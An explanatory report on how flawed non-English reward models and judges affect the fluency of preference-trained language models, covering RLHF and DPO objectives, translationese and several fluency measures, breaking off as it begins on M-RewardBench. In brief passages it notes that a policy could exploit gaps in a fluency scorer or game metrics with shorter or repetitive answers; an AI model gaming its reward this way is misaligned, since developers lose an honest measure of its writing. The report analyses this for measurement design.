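# How imperfect multilingual reward models affect the fluency of language models trained on preferences

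## What do fluency, reward models and preference optimisation mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then adapt it to answer people's requests. Late in that adaptation, they usually train it to produce responses that score well with a second model, which approximates human preferences. This scorer is either a reward model, which has learned from comparisons between responses, or a judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade them. Both kinds tend to be less reliable outside English. Developers of an assistant that writes Norwegian or Indonesian may therefore have to train it with a scorer that undervalues good prose in that language or fails to detect bad prose. This report is about how such training affects the assistant's own writing.

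### Fluency and translationese

Fluency is the quality of text that is grammatical, natural and reads as if a native speaker wrote it. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) define it in similar words in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, where they asked whether a judge with poor Norwegian can train a model that writes the language well. They hired native speakers to compare responses and told them to disregard factual accuracy, completeness, originality and length. A well-written Norwegian paragraph is therefore fluent even if it wrongly names Bergen as Norway's capital.

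The guidelines include examples of what to mark down. One is a grammatical error, "den første konge", meant as "the first king". Norwegian normally marks definiteness in such a phrase with both the article *den* and an ending on the noun, so the natural form is *den første kongen*. Two others copy English phrases word for word. "Gjøre en forskjell" copies "make a difference", and "jeg vil se deg neste gang" copies "I will see you next time", for which the guidelines suggest "sees neste gang".

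The last two are translationese, wording that is understandable and often grammatical but shows traces of the language it was translated from. Samuel and colleagues note that even professional human translators produce it. A language model can produce it without translating anything, because most models learn mainly from English text and English patterns carry over into their other languages. A grammar check alone would miss much of it.

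Fluency is separate from replying in the right language, although the annotation rules merge the two. Under those rules, a response that is even partly in English counts as less fluent than the Norwegian one beside it, regardless of its quality. Annotators need some such rule because they have to choose between the responses. But a model that answers a Norwegian question in flawless English has failed to reply in the user's language, and it may still write fluent Norwegian. A fluency score based on this rule can therefore drop just because the model has started to answer in English.

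### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text. The model learns grammar and idiom at this stage, but not yet how to hold a conversation. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained model receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name and then continues with a jumble of calendar facts and legislation, much as a web page might.

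Supervised finetuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the network to reproduce those answers, again one piece of text at a time. The network learns the question-and-answer format, but it is also trained on the exact wording of the answers, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Preference optimisation, the next stage, is any training that makes preferred responses more likely. It works on whole responses and uses bad examples as well as good ones. Lambert describes its effect as largely stylistic, so it can matter a good deal for how a model writes even though it adds little knowledge. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and adjusts to the reward it receives. Many developers now add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as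 mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Two kinds of scorer

A reward model starts as a language model. Its builders add a small output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, and train it on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, under which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

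$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi, D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("l" for loser). $D$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The reward model, with adjustable weights $\phi$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

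Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88 and a loss of about 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 0.12 and the loss about 2.13, so training would make a larger adjustment to correct the order. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same result as 3 and 1, because only the difference matters.

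This formula has no term for fluency. The reward model learns to reward whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones in its data, so if people chose the more complete answers, it learns to reward completeness. If the same translation program produced both responses in every pair for a language, the preferred and rejected responses contain much the same translationese, and the data barely train the reward model to penalise it. How the model scores idiomatic text would then depend on what it carried over from pretraining and from English.

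A judge needs no such training. The developer writes a prompt that explains how to grade, inserts the user's request and one or more responses, and reads the verdict. In Samuel and colleagues' work, for instance, the judge receives the Norwegian conversation and a human-written reference answer in English. It must comment in English on correctness, style, safety, reasoning and conciseness, and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. An English reply to a Norwegian query can score at most 2. The instructions tell the judge to consider whether the text is easy to read, but they don't include fluency as a separate criterion.

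The choice between a reward model and a judge depends partly on what data exist for the language. A reward model needs preference pairs, ideally in that language, and inherits their gaps. A judge needs only instructions and a model that can read the language, so its errors come from the model's grasp of the language and from what the instructions leave out. Samuel and colleagues chose a judge because they assumed that a lower-resource language would have no preference dataset.

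### Reward minus a penalty

Once a scorer exists, the policy can learn from it by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that the better-rated responses become more probable. The aim is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

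In this formula $D$ is a collection of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy itself writes the responses. $r(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model or judge. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, normally the one that came out of supervised finetuning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's:

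$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when their distributions agree and grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would seldom write. The developer chooses the number $\beta$, which sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

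Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. Its effect on fluency depends on the reference model. Staying close to a model that writes natural Norwegian helps to protect the policy's Norwegian. But if finetuning on translated answers has already made the reference model write translationese, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from translationese.

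For any given reward, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $Z(x)$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.2 higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy produces the higher-scoring answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often. This ratio is the same whether the 0.2 reflects a better answer or a scorer's error in favour of a calque. The formula also multiplies by the reference probability, so wording that the reference model almost never produces stays rare unless its advantage in score is large compared with $\beta$.

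### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula leads to a method that needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no text from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ then yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

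$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is again a set of preference pairs, with $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected, and $\sigma$, $\beta$, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ have the same meanings as before. Each fraction divides the probability that the current policy assigns to a response by the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The logarithm of this fraction, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as a score, so *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024), a test of reward models in many languages, classes a model trained with DPO as an "implicit" reward model.

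An update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the policy's implicit scores still rank the rejected response higher. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Lambert points out that it can therefore shrink while the probabilities of both responses fall, provided the rejected one's falls further.

DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but the preference pairs still need labels. If a judge model labels them, its mistakes become wrong labels in the training data. The model also trains on the text of the responses, so their source matters too.

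### Whose text the model learns from

Training is on-policy when the model learns from responses that the current policy has just written. It is off-policy when the responses come from another model, a translator or an older copy of the policy. Lambert warns that people who work on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, for text generated by the same version of the model before preference training began. This report uses the stricter sense but allows small departures for engineering reasons. For example, Samuel and colleagues sample responses from a copy three updates behind the policy so that all their processors can work at once, and they reasonably treat the training as on-policy.

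The reinforcement learning objective above requires on-policy text because it averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$. Supervised finetuning on answers from another source is off-policy. DPO can use either kind of text. In the original method, the reference model generates the pairs once, before training, so they become more off-policy as the policy changes. Developers who reuse a public dataset train on pairs generated by other models. Later online variants generate new pairs from the current policy during training.

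Off-policy training can raise the probability of phrases that the policy would almost never generate, because the preferred response comes from another source. In on-policy training, only the score comes from outside, and the policy must generate a phrase before the score can reinforce it. A poor scorer can still give the higher score to the worse of two phrasings, but it cannot add its own sentences to the training data.

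### Why languages other than English are exposed

Most preference data are in English. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as scarce and largely non-public for many other languages. Even French, a widely spoken language, makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open collection of conversations with chatbots. To collect more preference data, the paper's team uses a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, but the licence restricts the responses of proprietary models and some open-weight ones to analysis and evaluation, so developers cannot train on all of the published text.

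Lower-resource languages have little text for training models, and especially little instruction or preference data. Norwegian Bokmål, with about five million speakers, has several pretrained models but no human-written instruction dataset. *CAPO* (2025), a paper on learning from multilingual preferences, cites four earlier efforts to build preference data in several languages and reports that none of the datasets is public.

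Developers often fill the gap with machine translation. According to Samuel and colleagues, most instruction data for lower-resource languages is machine-translated from English. *IndoPref* (2025), which introduces a preference dataset for Indonesian, describes an earlier resource, Okapi, that reached 26 languages by translating its prompts. Tests of reward models also rely on translation. Gureja and colleagues built most of their benchmark by using Google Translate to translate an English one into 23 languages, and human reviewers then helped to filter out faulty items.

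*CAPO* uses translation more cleverly. Its preferred responses are machine translations corrected by a human editor, and its rejected responses are the uncorrected versions, so the labels carry some information about wording. However, there are only 100 examples for each of eight language pairs, and an edited translation may still follow the phrasing of the English source.

A developer in such a language may therefore have a reward model trained mainly on English preferences and example responses translated from English. The reward model could harm the finished model's fluency by pushing the policy towards bad phrasing, and the example text could also harm it. Fixing one would not repair damage caused by the other. The question is whether errors in the reward model carry over into the trained model's language, and if so, how.

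## How is a loss of fluency measured?

To find out whether a reward model's errors carry over to the language model, researchers have to compare the language model's writing before and after preference optimisation, or compare language models trained with different reward models. Because either method measures a difference between two sets of texts, both sets must be generated with the same prompts and sampling settings. The available measures vary considerably in cost and in the kind of bad writing they can detect.

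### Native speakers comparing pairs

The most direct method is to ask native speakers. Samuel and colleagues did this to compare three models. One was trained to respond in Norwegian by reinforcement learning from a judge, and another was trained on machine-translated answers. The third was Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model that also served as the judge. They chose 100 prompts written by native speakers, selecting those with the longest existing answers so that the models would write enough text to assess. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave three pairs of answers per prompt and 300 in all.

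Five master's students, all native speakers, first annotated ten practice examples and discussed their disagreements in a seminar. They then read all 300 pairs in random order and marked one response as more fluent or both as equal. They were supposed to choose one even if the difference was small. The guidelines told them to look for translationese, wrong word order, compounds wrongly split in two, wrong prepositions, repetitive language and abrupt transitions.

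The model that more annotators preferred received one point for the pair, and a tie gave each model half a point. A model's win rate is its average over the pairs. If $w$ is the share of wins, $t$ the share of ties and $n$ the number of pairs, the win rate and its standard error are

$$\hat p = w + \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - \hat p^{2}}{n}}$$

The standard error is how much the result typically varies by chance, depending on which prompts and responses are sampled. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result. For two equally fluent models and no ties, this margin is 9.8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 5.7 with 300. Ties reduce the variation, so if a third of the pairs are ties, as happened between the two models trained on Norwegian, the margins shrink to 8.0 and 4.6 points.

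Each pairing in the Norwegian study has 100 pairs, so the wider margins apply. For example, the 67.5% win rate of reinforcement learning over translated answers has an interval of roughly 60% to 75%, which is clearly above one half. But establishing a slight loss of fluency, such as a drop in win rate from 50% to 48%, would take about 2,400 pairs. The annotators each needed 15 to 20 hours for 300 pairs, so 2,400 would take each of them 120 to 160 hours. Using five annotators makes each verdict more reliable but does not increase the number of prompts.

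Native speakers can notice any of the faults discussed here, as well as faults that nobody thought to list. They are less good at noticing when a model overuses an acceptable construction, for example by putting it in every second answer. Because they ignore content when judging fluency, a policy could also win by writing smooth but empty prose, or by using simple sentences that leave little room for error. A fluency win rate therefore needs a separate check of whether the answers are useful.

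A cheaper method can cover many more languages. *MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading-comprehension benchmark in more than 300 languages, used social media to recruit people to rate the naturalness of 50 machine-written questions per language from one to three stars. These ratings may be enough to identify a language in which the model writes badly. But a single question is too short to show poor transitions, and each language has its own raters with their own standards, so averages are hard to compare across languages.

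### A trained fluency scorer

Human comparison is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training). Samuel and colleagues therefore trained a fluency scorer, a model that ranks texts by fluency alone. They built it like a reward model, starting from the pretrained Norwegian model NorMistral 11B, but it receives only the text, without a prompt.

The scorer's training pairs came from two sources. The first was a corpus of essays by learners of Norwegian, in which a faulty sentence is the rejected text and its corrected version the preferred one. For the second, the researchers took clean sentences from a Norwegian treebank and a collection of reviews, translated them into English with one model and back into Norwegian with another. The original is preferred and the back-translation rejected. The scorer learns mainly grammar from the essays, and it learns to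 mark down translationese and odd word choices from the back-translations.

When the annotators clearly preferred one response, the scorer ranked that response higher in 85.5% of cases. Individual annotators agreed with the consensus in 83.2% of cases, excluding ties. The scorer's result looks good by comparison, since each annotator's own vote counts towards the consensus, which if anything raises the annotators' agreement rate.

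However, two of the three pairings included Mistral Nemo, which lost most of its comparisons. The published win rates imply that always choosing the model with the better overall record, without looking at the text, would match roughly 86% of the clear preferences. So the 85.5% shows that the scorer can distinguish these three models, but it is weaker evidence that the scorer can rank two answers from the same model, or two checkpoints that differ only slightly. Samuel and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over 16 responses.

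Another weakness is that the scorer and the two policies trained on Norwegian share a base model, NorMistral. If pretraining left NorMistral unable to recognise some unnatural construction, a policy may produce it and the scorer may not penalise it. A second scorer built on an unrelated model would help expose these shared errors.

The scores are easy to misread. Samuel and colleagues use the logistic function to convert them to percentages, so a raw score of 2.47 becomes about 92%. Only comparisons between models are informative, because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model. A score of 92% does not mean that 92% of the sentences are fluent. English text also lowers the score. In one long training run, the fluency score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 updates, and the researchers traced the rise to the policy no longer answering in English.

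Both sources of training pairs consist of single sentences, so the scorer does not learn from them to penalise a paragraph that repeats the previous one. A policy trained with the scorer as its reward could exploit this gap. The Norwegian experiments used the scorer only for measurement, so training did not reward the policy for exploiting the scorer's weaknesses.

### Vocabulary and syntax across many responses

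Some unnaturalness can be seen only across many texts. One passive sentence in Chinese is unremarkable, but a model that uses the passive several times as often as Chinese writers do sounds foreign. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) therefore compare collections of model-written and native text, and ask whether a group of native speakers could have produced the model's collection.

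Their lexical measure compares how often each word occurs. Let $P$ be the distribution of words in native text and $Q$ the distribution in the model's text. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each lies from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose a language had only two words, an everyday one that native writers choose 80% of the time and a stiff one that they choose the other 20%. A model that uses each word half the time gives $M = (0.65, 0.35)$. With logarithms to base 2, the two KL terms are about 0.078 and 0.068, so the divergence is 0.073, or 7.3 on the paper's percentage scale. On this scale, identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no words in common score 100.

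The syntactic measure takes more steps. A parser first turns each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word is a node with a part-of-speech label and lines connect words that depend on each other. A method called the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel then compares two trees $T_1$ and $T_2$. It counts matching labels, relabels every node with its own label plus those of its neighbours, counts again, and repeats this once more:

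$$K(T_1,T_2) = \sum_{h=0}^{2}\ \sum_{v_1\in T_1,\,v_2\in T_2} \delta\big(\ell_h(v_1),\ell_h(v_2)\big)$$

Here $\ell_h(v)$ is the label of node $v$ after $h$ rounds, and $\delta$ is 1 if two labels are equal and 0 otherwise. For example, "he left" is a verb with a pronoun, and "he was released" is a verb with a pronoun and an auxiliary. In round 0, the verbs match and the pronouns match, which gives 2. In round 1, only the pronouns match, because each pronoun's only neighbour is a verb, while the two verbs have different neighbours. In round 2, nothing matches, so the total is 3. The similarity is about 0.41 after scaling so that every tree has a similarity of 1 with itself.

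Finally, the squared maximum mean discrepancy compares the two collections. It adds the average similarity within the native sentences to the average within the model's sentences and subtracts twice the average similarity between the collections:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N_h^2}\sum_{i,i'}K_{ii'} + \frac{1}{N_m^2}\sum_{j,j'}K_{jj'} - \frac{2}{N_hN_m}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}$$

$N_h$ and $N_m$ are the numbers of human and model sentences, $i$ and $i'$ index the human sentences, and $j$ and $j'$ index the model sentences. If native text contained only the two sentence types above, with 10% passives, and the model wrote 30% passives, the result would be about 0.047.

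Guo and colleagues asked six models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, to describe 3,722 popular Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with the native articles. Two sets of native articles also diverge from each other, because articles on different subjects use different words. For Chinese, this baseline divergence is 25.9 for vocabulary and 2.9 for syntax. Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to native text on both measures, scoring 33.3 and 10.3. The vocabulary gap was much smaller in English, where the best score was 23.3 against a baseline of 23.1.

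Counts of word-class sequences show where the difference comes from. In 40,000 sequences of each length, the pattern pronoun-auxiliary-verb, which is typical of the English passive, occurred 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. Chinese often omits the conjunction between two adjectives, and the pattern adjective-conjunction-adjective occurred 37, 4 and 22 times respectively.

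Both measures miss large classes of errors. The lexical one ignores word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence would not change the score. The syntactic one depends only on sentence structure, so it cannot detect the Norwegian preposition *på* used where *i* belongs. Both need a corpus of native text on matching subjects, and the syntactic one also needs a good parser, which most lower-resource languages lack.

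Text can also diverge from native writing without being badly written. A policy that opens every answer with the same well-formed sentence scores worse, although a reader of any single answer would find nothing wrong. The score can also improve without any training. When Guo and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes a model's choices more random, the vocabulary of every model moved closer to native Chinese. Researchers therefore have to keep the temperature fixed when they compare checkpoints.

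No human ratings confirm these metrics. Guo and colleagues tried to collect some, but their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts. The Norwegian annotators were able to judge it because they had trained attention and compared long responses in pairs, but even they rated a third of the pairs in the closest comparison as equal. Corpus measures are most useful for these ties, because a habit that readers don't notice in one pair may appear over thousands of sentences.

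### Minimal pairs

Researchers can measure fluency without sampling text by using minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one point, one natural and one not. They compute which sentence the model makes more probable. For instance, Swedish omits the article before an occupation, so *Jag är översättare* ("I am a translator") is natural, while *Jag är en översättare* copies the English article. A few hundred pairs take little computation, so the test can run at every checkpoint, with separate results for each type of error. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) uses minimal pairs to follow Swedish models through training, with one set for linguistic acceptability and others for idiomatic wording.

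Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) released a public dataset for the second purpose in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*. It contains 600 English subtitle lines that OPUS-MT, a small translation program, had turned into recognisable translationese. A native speaker tagged the faults in each translation and wrote a more idiomatic version. For "Poor little thing", the program wrote *Stackars lilla sak*, but Swedish uses *sak* only for objects, and the natural phrase is *Din stackare*. For "Let's go", it wrote *Låt oss gå*, where the annotator preferred *Nu går vi*.

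As these examples show, most items are alternative translations of a whole sentence and differ in several words. To compare sentences of unequal length, Kunz and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text:

$$\mathrm{MeanLP}(x) = \frac{\log p(x)}{|x|}$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $x$, and $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the whole sentence, the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the human version has the higher average. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

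Kunz and colleagues tested 16 language models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. When the models saw only the Swedish sentences, accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 58.3%, and nine models scored below 50%. With 600 pairs, the 95% margin around 50% is 4 points, and most of these scores fall within it. It is therefore fairer to say that most of the models had no reliable preference for good Swedish than to describe the result as a bias towards translationese, as Kunz and colleagues do. The bias was clear when the prompt included the English line and asked for a translation. Every model then scored below 50%, and some scored only about a third. Including up to ten preceding lines of dialogue helped, but only two models ever scored above 50%.

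When the prompt contained no English, the best model of each family preferred the faulty version in 37% to 45% of the pairs tagged with a grammatical error. The range was the same for pairs tagged as overly literal translations, but it rose to between 54% and 71% when the prompt included the English line and ten lines of context. This increase matters for assistants whose instructions or source documents are in English.

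Averaging over tokens introduces its own bias. Suppose a model gives *Jag är översättare* a total probability of 0.00002 over three tokens, and *Jag är en översättare* 0.000016 over four. The natural sentence is more probable but ranks lower on average log-probability, at −3.6 against −2.8. The extra article is easy to predict and makes the noun after it easier to predict too. Scores can also depend heavily on which pairs are included. On an older set of Swedish pairs, a Llama model with further training on Scandinavian text scored 49% overall, but 81% on the pairs in which the sentences had equal length and annotators agreed that the alternative was clearly better.

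Minimal pairs also compare sentences that the policy may never write itself. A model can assign a higher probability to the idiomatic sentence than to the translationese one and still write a third, worse sentence when it answers freely. DPO in particular trains the relative probability of two given texts, so accuracy can rise with little change in the model's own prose if the training pairs resemble the test pairs.

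### Perplexity

Perplexity turns the same average into a score for free text. A researcher passes the policy's responses to an independent language model and computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\big(-\mathrm{MeanLP}(x)\big)$$

If the independent model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means the text is predictable. Garbled sentences and stray characters usually raise perplexity sharply, so the measure is good for detecting text that has broken down completely.

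Perplexity has well-documented faults as a measure of fluency. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early English model, to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. The average perplexity was 412. It fell to 36 when they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once at the end, and to 4.8 after twelve copies. The repetition ruined the text, but each copy was easy to predict from the previous one. In a larger set of passages, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. Short texts also scored worse than long ones, so a policy that learns to write longer answers can seem to gain fluency.

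A stronger scoring model does not fix the problem with repetition. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), a study of methods for steering models, reports low perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B for repetitive, incoherent answers. One remedy is to combine perplexity with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. A text with no repeated two-word sequences and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.33. A text with a distinct share of 0.3 and a perplexity of 5 scores only 0.06, although perplexity alone would rank this second text first.

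That correction handles repetition but not blandness, because stock phrases are more predictable than vivid idioms, and a text that varies its stock phrases passes both tests. The Swedish results imply a further problem in lower-resource languages. If the independent model assigns idiomatic wording no higher a probability than the literal version, translationese will score well on perplexity.

Using the reference model as the judge of perplexity is worse still, because of an identity that links the two quantities. For text that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes,

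$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = H(\pi_\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. Preference optimisation often makes output less varied. If entropy falls from 2 to 1 per token while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.3, the left side drops from 2 to 1.3 and perplexity from about 7.4 to 3.7. The policy has moved away from the reference model and become more monotonous, and its perplexity has halved.

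### Language identification

A program that identifies languages can check whether the policy still answers in the user's language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this in 15 languages, using the open-source classifier fastText. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing responses that contain no stray foreign word. If 20 of 100 responses contain an English line and 8 of the remaining 80 contain an isolated English word, the two rates are 80% and 90%.

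The line-level pass rate is strict because one line in the wrong language fails the whole response. If a model gives ten answers of ten lines each, and every answer has one English line, the pass rate is 0% even though 90% of the lines are correct. For this reason, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports both the pass rate and the percentage of correct lines. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) adds a graded measure, language confusion entropy, to the pass-or-fail rates.

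The word-level check misses English words in languages that use the Latin alphabet, because there it only looks for characters from outside the language's script. An English word in the middle of an Indonesian sentence therefore passes. For languages in other scripts, such as Arabic or Korean, the check searches for English words from a dictionary. Marchisio and colleagues also cut responses off after 100 tokens and skip lines of four words or fewer. A policy can improve its rate by giving shorter answers, since these have fewer opportunities to fail.

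Closely related languages are another problem, because a prompt can be valid in more than one of them. Mistral Nemo answered the Norwegian prompt "Beskriv Eurovision" in Danish, and Samuel and colleagues accept this as correct because the prompt is also valid Danish. The answer would count as a failure in a pass rate based only on Norwegian responses.

Even so, these rates can detect effects of preference optimisation. Marchisio and colleagues finetuned a base model from Cohere and then applied preference tuning. With English data only, the line-level rate fell from 77.8% to 74.3% after preference tuning, and the word-level rate from 96.2% to 90.9%. With half of the preference data in other languages, the line-level rate rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, but the word-level rate fell from 95.5% to 93.4%, a decline that the line-level rate alone would not have shown.

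Even when a classifier finds that all of a model's texts are in the intended language, their grammar may be poor or their phrasing unnatural. In Guo and colleagues' study, more than 99% of the texts were in the intended language, and the researchers removed the rest before measuring. The English-like passives in Llama's Chinese therefore all come from text that the classifier had accepted.

### Counting grammatical errors

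Errors per thousand words would be the easiest measure to interpret if there were a reliable way to count them. Large language models, which many developers would use for this, may be unreliable. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that the models it tested were close to chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, even in languages they wrote competently. Their usual mistake was to accept faulty sentences.

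An automatic counter that misses some errors can still reveal a trend if the share it misses stays constant, but that is unlikely. *M-GATE* suggests that models accept errors that are common in real usage because they have learned to treat them as normal. Training that replaced rare errors with common ones would then lower the count without improving the grammar. A policy can also lower its count by avoiding difficult constructions. For most languages, it is safer to have trained native speakers count the errors in a modest sample, and their count can also be used to check any automatic counter.

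### Combining the measures during training

A useful design measures wrong language, wrong grammar and unnatural phrasing separately before it produces any overall score. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The evaluation first identifies the language of each response and reports the share in the wrong language as a separate result. The fluency scorer then grades only the responses in the right language, so that a switch to English is not counted as bad Norwegian. Two sets of minimal pairs, one for grammar and one for translationese, help show which kind of fault is increasing. Where native text and a parser are available, the corpus measures also help check for patterns that recur across many answers.

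These results need to appear beside the training figures. Samuel and colleagues recorded average reward, KL divergence, entropy and response length throughout a long run and measured fluency every 25 updates. Plotting fluency against KL divergence, as well as against the number of updates, makes runs with different learning rates easier to compare. A fall in fluency while reward still rises is the sign of overoptimisation to look for. The accompanying changes suggest where the problem lies:

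| What changes while reward and KL divergence rise | Likely problem | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| The language pass rate falls, but the scorer's grades for the remaining responses hold steady | Switching language | The failed responses, including any in a closely related language |
| The pass rate holds, but the scorer's grades and accuracy on grammar pairs fall | Wrong grammar | A hand count of errors in a sample |
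| Grammar pairs hold, but accuracy on translationese pairs falls and syntactic divergence grows | Unnatural phrasing | Comparisons by native speakers |
| Entropy and perplexity fall while lexical divergence grows | Repetitive or formulaic writing | The share of distinct two-word sequences, and several whole answers read together |

Native speakers should then compare the starting checkpoint with the one that has the highest reward, and also with an intermediate checkpoint if the automatic measures disagree. Their time is best spent on these few comparisons, using enough prompts to detect the smallest loss in fluency that matters.

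These measurements alone can't identify the cause of a decline in fluency. The scorer or the training responses could be responsible, but long training on any reward may also erode what the policy learned before. To attribute the decline to the scorer, a researcher needs a second run with the same starting model, prompts and source of responses but a different scorer, and has to compare the two runs at similar KL divergence.

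## How well do reward models judge writing outside English?

Comparing two training runs that differ only in their scorer is useful only if the researcher knows how good each scorer is and which mistakes it tends to make. Most tests measure whether a scorer picks the better answer, but few measure its separate ability to pick the better wording. For example, a scorer may follow an argument in Norwegian well but fail to notice that the sentences are structured like English ones.

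### Accuracy on translated preferences

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench, an English benchmark. It has 2,869 items in each of 23 languages. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and a reward model gets it right by rating the better one higher, so guessing would give 50%. About half of the items test reasoning, 736 test safety and 703 are general chat.

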